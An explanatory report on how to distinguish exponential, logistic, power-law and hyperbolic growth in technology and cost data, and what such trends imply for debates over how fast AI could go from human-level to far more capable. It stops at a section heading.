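# Exponential Growth in Technology and Biology, and What It Implies for the Speed of AI Takeoff

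## Growth curves and the question of takeoff speed

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Savings at compound interest grow this way, and so does a colony of bacteria while its food lasts. Many technologies have grown almost exponentially over long periods. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the stronger claim that technological progress has accelerated throughout its history.

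These curves matter for AI because AI may eventually do the research that improves later AI. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable, and they disagree over whether it would take days or decades. Much of the disagreement concerns two kinds of growth that can look alike for years. In the first, an industry can grow exponentially at a steady rate by bringing in ever more engineers, factories and money from outside. In the second, a process feeds its output back into its own growth, so its percentage growth rate may rise.

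### Five curves from the same start

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and gains about a tenth in its first year. The table gives its value after *t* years under five rules.

| Year | Linear | Power law | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 + 0.1*t* | (1 + *t*/20)² | 20 / (1 + 19 × 1.1⁻ᵗ) | 1.1ᵗ | 1 / (1 − *t*/10) |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
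| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 | none |
| 40 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 45.3 | none |
| 60 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 304.5 | none |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. In a power law, one quantity is proportional to a fixed power of another; here, the quantity is proportional to the square of the time since 20 years before the table begins. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor every year, here 1.1. A logistic curve starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling, here 20. It reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, around year 31, and after that the amount added each year shrinks.

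The percentage rate of hyperbolic growth rises in proportion to the quantity, from 10% a year when the quantity is 1 to 20% at 2 and 40% at 4. Any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential, and hyperbolic growth is the kind that would reach infinity at a finite date, here year 10, so the column stops there. No real quantity reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems frictions usually lower the growth rate well before that date, so the full curve ends up S-shaped. A claim of hyperbolic growth therefore applies to only part of the curve, and the practical question is how far that part extends.

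The curves differ most clearly in doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. The linear quantity takes 10 years to double the first time, 20 the second and 40 the third. Under the power law, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The exponential quantity always doubles every 7.3 years. The logistic quantity doubles almost as fast early on, but it can't double again once it has passed 10. The hyperbolic quantity doubles in 5 years, then in 2.5, then in 1.25, and so on, and all these intervals add up to exactly 10 years.

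A constant doubling time is also what makes an exponential look straight on a logarithmic scale. On such a scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log A(*t*) = log A(0) + *t* × log 1.1

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale, exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the growth rate. Linear, power-law and logistic growth appear as curves that flatten over time, while hyperbolic growth appears as a curve that steepens. When several exponentials are multiplied, their slopes add. Genewein and colleagues combine three annual growth factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for increased spending on it and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual rise in "effective compute", meaning computing power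 adjusted for the quality of the algorithms that run on it. They note that each factor is uncertain.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

None of the three trends just multiplied requires AI to improve itself. The classic argument that it would comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again.

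In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated this argument as a series of premises. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any person, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise is conditional on no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention getting in the way. Chalmers conservatively defines "soon" as "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the last step. He notes that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

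Good's argument therefore implies that machines will improve, but not how quickly. It also does not guarantee an explosion, since each machine can be better than the last while their abilities level off. If one generation gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never passes 20. For an explosion, Good needs something like the condition that Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, which says that a given increase in the intelligence of the designers yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what they can design.

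He also needs the cycle to be short. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates this with the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron gave rise to 1.0006 neutrons on average, and the intensity doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Both cases are plain exponentials with the same multiplication per cycle, but they differ in generation time, the time one full cycle of a feedback loop takes. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the arithmetic applies to any feedback loop, so growth can be explosive in the everyday sense without being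 super-exponential.

A second argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, does produce super-exponential growth. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and AI takes over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The table's hyperbolic column follows the same halving pattern. Chalmers notes that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, and the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that two years of design work always produces a doubling. Yudkowsky put forward a version of the argument in 1996 and has since dropped it.

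### What counts as a fast takeoff

People who debate takeoff speed have not always measured the same interval. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the question widely known, measures from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also identifies a "crossover" within this interval, the point after which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement.

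The guide uses Google's search engine to show how far from crossover a useful technology can be. If Google made the engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Search does contribute to its own improvement, but far less than outside effort does.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses an earlier starting point. He measures the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run a copy for every worker replaced. Davidson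 admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving vehicles could push AI past 5%, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. Wages make up roughly half of a $100 trillion world economy, so AI at the 20% threshold could add about $10 trillion a year.

His best guess is that training the later AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the earlier one, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. In his simulation, with best-guess inputs, crossing the gap takes about 12 years if people do all the work, and about 5 if AI takes over tasks in research and the wider economy as it becomes able to. Across many runs with varied inputs, the median is about 3 years, with a tenth of runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. These figures rest on guesses about quantities that nobody has measured, but they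 show how much difference feedback can make even when everything else stays the same.

A third definition is based only on economic output. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before any two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would involve the fastest global growth on record. He expects a slow takeoff but puts the probability of a fast one at about one in three.

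A major advantage of the economic test is that statisticians already collect the data, but output can grow at a very different pace from AI's capabilities. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI advances gradually but makes up a negligible part of the economy until shortly before it dominates. If AI accounted for one millionth of output and grew tenfold a year while everything else grew by 3%, total output would rise by 3% in the first year, 11% in the fifth, 74% in the sixth and about fivefold in the seventh, even though the AI part grew at the same exponential rate throughout. AI could also improve explosively while bottlenecks held back its economic effect, which is why Davidson does not use growth in output as his main measure.

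The word "slow" has also caused confusion. An Astral Codex Ten essay on Davidson's report notes that a three-year takeoff can be continuous and still terrifying. A gradual takeoff can bring strong AI sooner than a sudden one, because moderately capable systems are already speeding up research at a stage when researchers in the sudden scenario are still waiting for a breakthrough.

From here on, "takeoff" means the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable. Bostrom uses the same interval, and Good's argument concerns it too. Bostrom's speed categories are less useful, because "moderate" covers both three months and nine years, so here "fast" means months or less and "slow" means many years. This report labels Davidson's and Christiano's measures by name.

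### Two arguments from the same history

The history of steady exponentials supports opposite forecasts, depending on what one takes to have produced it. Yudkowsky sets out both sides, and attributes the gradual one, with some caution, to the economist Robin Hanson. In a somewhat fuller form, the steady-trend argument runs:

1. Many technologies, computing among them, have improved at roughly constant percentage rates for decades.
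2. Those rates held through upheavals: wars, slumps, changes of technical method, and new tools that made researchers more productive.
3. AI has been improving in the same way.
4. AI that does research is one more upheaval of this kind, a new contributor among very many, and no single system will supply more than a small part of the total progress.
5. Therefore AI will go on improving at roughly its present percentage rate.

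The feedback argument starts from the people behind the trends:

1. Human minds of fixed speed and design produced the past exponentials. People could not use their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.
2. The pace of research depends on how much thinking goes into it, and on how fast and how good that thinking is.
3. AI will come to do the research that improves AI, and the results will go back into larger, faster or better-designed AI.
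4. Each round of improvement adds more to the capacity for research than the rising difficulty of the remaining problems takes away.
5. Therefore the percentage rate will itself rise, and the exponentials will steepen.

Steady growth could still bring rapid change. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in four years without any feedback. The gradual view also allows the growth rate to change. Yudkowsky describes a version he calls "intelligence combustion", in which growth shifts smoothly to a higher rate as AI takes on more of the world's thinking. He cites Hanson's prediction of an economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

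Several of these premises need evidence. The claims that growth rates are constant and that they survive upheavals are historical, and can be checked against data on many technologies. Whether AI belongs with those technologies depends partly on what one measures. Genewein and colleagues observe that if each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by a constant factor, then exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it also grows exponentially.

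Few would dispute that human brains have stayed much the same, but the number of people doing research has grown, so the feedback argument depends on how much of the old trends came from growing numbers and budgets. It also requires that research be limited by thinking rather than by experiments, chips or factories. Its most vulnerable premise is that improvement outpaces the rising difficulty of further improvement. Yudkowsky calls the contrary case the "intelligence fizzle", in which exponentially more effort brings only linear gains. In chess, for example, exponentially more computing power seems to raise an unchanged program's playing strength only linearly. But chess algorithms have also improved, and an AI that did research would be working on the algorithms.

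## How to tell exponential growth from other curves

The steady-trend argument depends on growth rates having stayed constant. To check this for a single technology, an analyst chooses a measure, takes logarithms, fits a straight line, examines where the data depart from it, fits rival curves, and compares each curve's forecasts with later data. These steps are simple, but many records contain only ten or twenty annual readings, and any step can lead the analyst to mistake another curve for an exponential or to miss a real one.

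### Choosing a measure

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a panel rates a machine 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive years, which is linear growth. If the panel replaces each rating with 2 to that power, the scores are 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is exponential growth. If it uses 60 / (6 − rating) instead, the scores are 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60, which is hyperbolic growth that would reach infinity in year 6. All three scales put the machine's yearly versions in the same order, so if the ratings indicate only order, no curve is more correct than the others.

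The measure therefore needs to be one whose ratios mean something independently of the chart. A ten-hour task takes twice as long as a five-hour one, and ten dollars is twice as much money as five. Even then, the doubling time depends on which aspect one measures. If the radius of a telescope mirror grows by 10% a year, its area grows by 21% a year and doubles in half the time. Both are exponential, because raising an exponential to a fixed power gives another exponential.

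Test scores often have no natural unit. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines several mathematics tests into one index. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and Epoch then sets the scale so that two chosen AI models, Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. A steady gain on this index is a steady rise in the logarithm of the odds of answering a given question correctly. The same progress would have been exponential if Epoch had reported the odds themselves.

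A unit can also stay the same while the product changes. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes this as the problem of finding invariant units. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is a good unit, although making generation cleaner and safer has added to its cost. A television set is a poor one because sets have become much better.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

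With natural logarithms, the model to fit is:

log y(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t* + error

The usual method, least squares, finds the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The annual growth factor is then eᵇ, and the doubling time is 0.693 / *b* years. For example, a slope of 0.10 means growth of 10.5% a year and a doubling time of 6.9 years.

Fitting a curve to raw values can give a very different answer from fitting it to their logarithms. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 512 over ten readings. A curve that misses the first reading by 10% has a squared error of 0.01 there, while a 10% miss on the last reading gives a squared error of about 2,600. If the curve misses every reading by 10%, the last three account for 98% of the total squared error, so the fit depends almost entirely on them. On logarithms, a 10% miss counts the same in every year. *Are AI Capabilities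 Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to raw values of the length of task that AI models can complete, so the newest models largely determine where the curve bends. Raw values are the right choice if errors have the same absolute size at every level, but errors in prices and performance figures seem more likely to be a percentage of the value.

People often support a fitted exponential by quoting its R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for:

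R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

A steadily rising series varies so much around its average that almost any rising curve accounts for most of the variation, so a high R² (the share accounted for) is weak evidence that growth is exponential. The power law (1 + *t*/20)² isn't exponential anywhere, yet a straight line fitted to its logarithm over the first 20 years has an R² of 0.99. In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) generated thousands of 26-point data sets from one S-shaped formula, added random noise, and fitted nine S-shaped formulas to each. Even at the highest noise level, all nine had an average adjusted R², which penalises extra parameters, above 0.99, and picking the formula with the highest value identified the true one only 35% of the time.

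A straight line can fit data moderately well even when there is no trend. *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (Nelson and Kang, 1983) examined random walks with no tendency to rise or fall, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Fitting a straight line to these series still gave an R² of about 0.44, regardless of their length, and standard statistical tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

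The errors left over from the fit, called residuals, are more informative than R². If growth is exponential and the errors are independent, the residuals should scatter around zero with no pattern in time. If the growth rate is falling, as in a power law or a logistic curve, the data lie below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, so the residuals form an arch. Hyperbolic growth produces a trough. However, Nelson and Kang found that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk creates regular-looking cycles as an artefact, so a smooth arch in a short series can be chance.

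### Errors that accumulate

A fixed line treats each year's error as temporary. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 10% one year, the price should be back on the line once the shortage ends. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one finished:

Fixed line: *y*(*t*) = *a* + *μt* + *e*(*t*)

Random walk with drift: *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

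Here *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, *μ* is its average annual change, and *e* and *n* are random errors. Both models describe exponential growth, and without the errors they would be identical. The random walk adds up all past errors, so a bad year lowers the expected level in every later year, though the expected growth rate stays the same.

This makes long forecasts much less certain. If independent annual shocks have a standard deviation of 10%, their sum over *h* years has a standard deviation of 10% × √*h*, or about 32% after ten years. The growth rate *μ* is also uncertain. Under a random walk, its estimate is the last reading minus the first, divided by the years between them, because the readings in between cancel out. Eleven annual readings therefore give a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which also accumulates over the forecast. With both sources of error,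 a 95% range for a ten-year forecast extends a factor of 2.4 above and below the central figure. With the same number of readings and errors of 10% around a fixed line, the factor would be 1.4.

*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, fits two models to visitor numbers. Both estimate growth of 0.17 million people a year, but the one with accumulating errors has much wider forecast ranges.

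Short records rarely show whether a technology follows a fixed exponential trend line or a random walk with a steady average growth rate. Farmer and Lafond base their forecast-error formula for technology costs on the random walk, but they note that most of their series are much too short for the standard test to work. This is a problem for the steady-trend argument, which says that growth rates persist through wars and slumps. The growth rate persists under both models, but only the fixed line implies that the technology later catches up to where it would have been without the interruption.

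Random growth can look like an S-curve. *Determinism, Noise, and Spurious Estimations in a Generalised Model of Population Growth* describes a model population whose growth rate per head fluctuates at random. Depending on the model's settings, the population's growth resembles an exponential or logistic curve, regardless of how it would have grown without the noise. Statistical fits to these curves are highly significant.

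### Comparing rival curves

A fitted exponential means little until someone has tried the alternatives: a straight line in the raw values, a power law, a logistic curve, a hyperbola, and perhaps two exponentials with a break between them. Some of these have more adjustable numbers, or parameters, than others, and extra parameters usually allow a closer fit. A logistic curve can match an exponential almost perfectly if its ceiling is enormous, so its best fit is never meaningfully worse. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter:

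AIC = −2 log *L* + 2*k*

BIC = −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*

*L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted curve, *k* is the number of parameters, and *n* is the number of readings. A lower score is better. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the first term equals *n* × log(*RSS*/*n*) plus a constant, where *RSS* is the sum of squared residuals.

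For small samples, statisticians add 2*k*(*k* + 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1) to the AIC and call the result AICc. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* gives the common rule of thumb of using AICc when there are fewer than 40 readings per parameter. An exponential has two parameters, so the rule applies to any series of fewer than 80 readings.

Penalties for extra parameters matter a great deal with so few readings. With ten readings, going from an exponential to a three-parameter logistic curve raises the AICc penalty by 4.3, so the logistic curve scores better only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by more than 35%. With twenty readings, the penalty rises by 2.8 and the cut must exceed 13%. The BIC penalty rises by 2.3 with ten readings and by 3.0 with twenty.

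A better AICc score may still be weak evidence for a curve. *The Rules of Human T Cell Fate in vivo* reports a rule of thumb that a difference below 2 doesn't support the better-scoring curve, a difference of 6 is sufficient to support it, and a difference above 10 supports it with confidence. For the logistic curve to score better by 10, its squared residuals would have to be 76% smaller than the exponential's with ten readings, or 47% smaller with twenty.

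In Spiess and Neumeyer's simulations, AICc and BIC did much better than R². They picked the true formula 82% to 84% of the time when the noise was 1% of the data's range or less, in the two settings for which the study gives selection rates. At 4% noise, they picked it about half the time. Each data set had 26 points covering the S-curve from bottom to top, which is far more data than we would have for a young technology.

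Information criteria also have limits that more data wouldn't remove. They rank only the curves the analyst includes, so the best-scoring curve may still be wrong. Their usual form assumes independent errors, so if shocks accumulate, a complicated curve can score best by fitting the resulting random walk. The analyst also can't directly compare a score computed on logarithms with one computed on raw values, because the likelihoods refer to different quantities.

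### Testing forecasts on later data

A stricter test checks the curve against data not used to fit it, most simply the end of the series. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes how Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to processors from 1970 to 2014 and then forecast the years to 2018. All the later readings fell within the forecast range. This is reassuring, but four years is a short test after 44 years of data, and a wide enough range would contain almost any outcome. In practice, ranges are more often too narrow than too wide. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, attributes this to the fact that models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

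Hindcasting repeats the test from many past dates. The analyst picks a year, fits the curve only to data up to that year, forecasts the later years and records the errors, then repeats this for each following year. Farmer and Lafond fitted only the six most recent years of data each time. With that window, a 20-year series yields 105 forecasts.

But those 105 forecasts come from only 20 readings, and they overlap. Forecasts for 2010 made in 2000 and in 2001 share nine years of unpredictable events, so if one is far off, the other probably is too. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond generated artificial series of the same lengths, ran the same forecasts on them, and compared the errors with those from the real data. They also pooled many technologies, which gives much more data but requires assuming that all of them follow the same kind of random process.

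Expanding-window cross-validation uses all the data up to each date instead of only the most recent years. In Epoch AI's version, the first window contains at least four or five readings. Epoch fits every candidate curve to the window, measures the errors on later readings, then adds one reading to the window and repeats the process. It chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the following six months, which prevents an analyst from picking whichever horizon favours a preferred curve. It then checks whether removing any single reading would change which curve performs best. When Epoch applied this method to AI capabilities, several curves performed well enough that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

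Forecast tests don't need a formula for penalising complexity, because a curve fitted to noise tends to predict new data badly. But if there are only ten readings and the first fit uses five, only five rounds of testing remain, and one odd reading can decide the result. The tests can show that a curve would have forecast badly in the past, but they can't distinguish between two curves that diverge only after the last reading.

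### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

The logistic curve 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2⁻ᵗ) starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. The table compares it with a pure exponential that also starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
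| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 9 | 512 | 339 | 34% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

Between years 6 and 7, when the exponential curve is at 100, the logistic curve is at 91. Measurement errors of 10% to 20% hide that gap. The difference is obvious when the exponential curve reaches 1,000 and the logistic curve reaches 500, but by then the quantity has reached its inflection point.

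The bend is even harder to see in practice, because the analyst doesn't know the true growth rate. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the logistic readings for years 0 to 7 gives growth of 97% a year instead of 100%, and it comes within 4% of every reading. Estimating the ceiling directly doesn't help much either. Suppose the analyst knows the starting value and the initial growth rate exactly, and uses the year 7 reading to calculate the ceiling. If that reading is 10% too low, the estimate is about 500. If it is 10% too high, the estimate is about 5,000, and if it is 13% too high, there appears to be no ceiling.

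Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty to the equation behind the logistic curve:

d*y*/d*t* = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is far below *L*, the factor in brackets is close to 1, so we can estimate *k* from early readings but learn very little about *L*. Readings after the inflection point are mainly useful for estimating *L*.

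Real growth may also slow down in some other way. If a quantity grew exactly exponentially until it reached half its ceiling and only then began to slow, no number of perfect measurements taken before that point would show where the ceiling is. Sales of a new product could follow this pattern, because the first buyers may differ from the majority. In that case, early sales would not show when the market will fill up.

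S-curves fitted too early tend to predict that growth will level off too soon. Sandberg and colleagues find that the estimated inflection point is usually close to the present, and the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level. They cite forecasts of peak oil as an example. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have since predicted an imminent world peak many times, but production kept rising. Similarly, a model published in July 2020 predicted 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

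Early data on logistic growth leave its ceiling and turning point uncertain. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) obtained an excellent fit to a logistic series, but with only early and middle readings, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide. In *Predictability* (2020), Castro, Ares and colleagues conclude that nobody can calculate the turning point of a growing epidemic with certainty before it arrives.

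A good exponential fit is not evidence against a ceiling, nor is a good logistic fit to early data evidence that the ceiling is near. Information from outside the data can help estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 simulations, each with five noisy readings taken before the inflection point of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, though single trials were far less reliable. Sometimes the ceiling has a known upper bound. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are in the population. Physical limits may provide a similar bound for some technologies, but knowing a distant limit is little help in predicting when growth will start to slow.

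### Which series get recorded

All these methods start from recorded data. A technology that fails early leaves few readings or none, so a collection of long series will overrepresent successes. Farmer and Lafond selected their data mainly by availability. From 66 technologies, they then dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This suited their aim of forecasting technologies that improve, but the remaining 53 can't show how common improvement is. Farmer and Lafond also judged improvement over each complete series, so someone forecasting from an early year wouldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

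Many charts also show only record-setters, such as the fastest computer or the highest-scoring AI model. Records are the right data for questions about the frontier, but a series of records can only rise, even when nothing is improving. Suppose 100 teams, one after another, each draw a number from the same bell curve. On average, about five of them will set a new record, and a chart of only the records would look like progress.

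Extra attempts also raise the best result. The best of 10 draws is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, so growth in the number of competitors can look like growth in ability. Measurement error also inflates records, because an overestimate is more likely than an underestimate to set one.

Epoch AI points out that more frequent model releases can also make progress look faster than it is on a chart with one point per record. It therefore repeated its analysis on a daily series that fills in the values between records, and on the main numbered releases of three companies, whether or not they set records. Its broad conclusions held in each version.

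## Cost and performance trends across technologies

Most records are short, so the best evidence on whether technologies improve exponentially comes from studies that pool many records. Three such studies draw mainly on the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others built at the Santa Fe Institute. Its usual measure of progress is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity.

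### Six formulas and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware and energy technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. In every formula, the logarithm of unit cost is a linear function of one or two other variables.

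| Formula | What the logarithm of cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Logarithm of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Logarithm of cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Logarithm of annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Logarithms of annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and the logarithm of cumulative production |

The first row is the generalised Moore's law, under which each technology's cost changes exponentially with time at its own rate. The second is Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. Goddard attributed falling costs to economies of scale, so his formula uses only the number of units made in a given year.

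Nagy and his co-authors tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means using earlier data to forecast later costs that are already known. They scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs. The Nordhaus formula fit past data well, but the researchers left it out of the ranking because its forecast errors were so large and erratic, which is typical of overfitting. The formula uses both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so a short record gives little information about how much each contributes.

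Of the other five, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worst over short horizons, and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worst over long ones. Moore's law also fell somewhat further behind Wright's over long horizons, where a test at the 5% level nearly rejected it in favour of Wright's. But these differences were small, partly because cumulative production in the data also grew roughly exponentially. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

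The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, by about 0.025 a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate. For example, Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from household solar panels. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of 2 (3 to 12 cents), and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about 5 (0.4 to 11 cents).

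The study is good evidence that costs are somewhat predictable, but weaker evidence that they follow an exponential. None of the six formulas it compared has a floor below which cost cannot fall, so it did not test an S-curve that levels off. When Nagy and his co-authors fitted exponentials to the individual series, the fit ranged from very good to rather poor.

### A forecast with its error band

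Farmer and Lafond used only the generalised Moore's law, and tried to predict how wrong its forecasts would be. They treated cost as a random walk with drift. In the 53 technologies they kept, shocks also tended to continue into the following year, so they added a term for this:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *μ* + *v*(*t*) + *θ* × *v*(*t* − 1)

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of unit cost, *μ* is its average annual change, *v*(*t*) is the new random shock in year *t*, and *θ* is the share of last year's shock that carries over. They set *θ* at 0.63 for every technology. A shock that raises cost by 10% in one year therefore tends to raise it by about another 6% the next year.

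The forecast simply starts from the latest cost and extends the average rate of change over the past *m* years. The expected squared error is:

*V* = *K*² × *A* / (1 + *θ*²)

*A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*V* is the variance of the forecast error in logarithms, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *K* is the standard deviation of the annual changes in *y*. *A* stands for the second line. In its last bracket, *τ* represents new shocks that accumulate during the forecast, and *τ*²/*m* represents the error in the estimated growth rate, which matters more when the forecast is longer or the record is shorter. The formula works best when *m* is large. With a short record, *K* is also uncertain, which widens the range.

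Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They had 33 annual changes, with *μ* = −0.10 and *K* = 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead:

Central forecast = 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = $0.15 per watt

*τ* + *τ*²/*m* = 17 + 289/33 = 25.76

*A* = −1.26 + 2.619 × 25.76 = 66.2

*V* = 0.0225 × 66.2 / 1.397 = 1.07

The standard deviation is the square root of *V*, or 1.03. Two standard deviations either way give a 95% range, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by 7.9. The price in 2030 should therefore lie between $0.02 and $1.18 per watt. The central forecast is a fall of more than 80%, but the price has about a 5% chance of being higher than in 2013. If shocks did not carry over, so that *θ* was zero, the factor would be 4.6 instead of 7.9.

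Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, whereas the version without carry-over predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. But they chose *θ* = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match, and the estimates from individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. The overall size of the errors is therefore not an independent test, though it is notable that a single value of *θ* worked at nearly every horizon.

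Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they lengthened the record behind each forecast from 4 annual changes to 16, about as they would if growth rates were constant. If a technology's rate drifted over time, readings from 15 years ago should make the forecast worse. This is a better test of whether growth rates are stable, and the result directly supports the steady-trend argument, although fewer than half of the technologies had records long enough for the longest window.

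Two other results favour it less. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, as they would if some trends were flattening. Few technologies have records that long, so this could also reflect peculiarities of those few. Fast-improving technologies, the ones most like computing, were also the least predictable, so their forecasts have the widest error bands. On average, the standard deviation of annual changes was about 0.10 for a technology with a *μ* of −0.10 and about 0.40 for one with a *μ* of −0.50.

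### Adding production and patents

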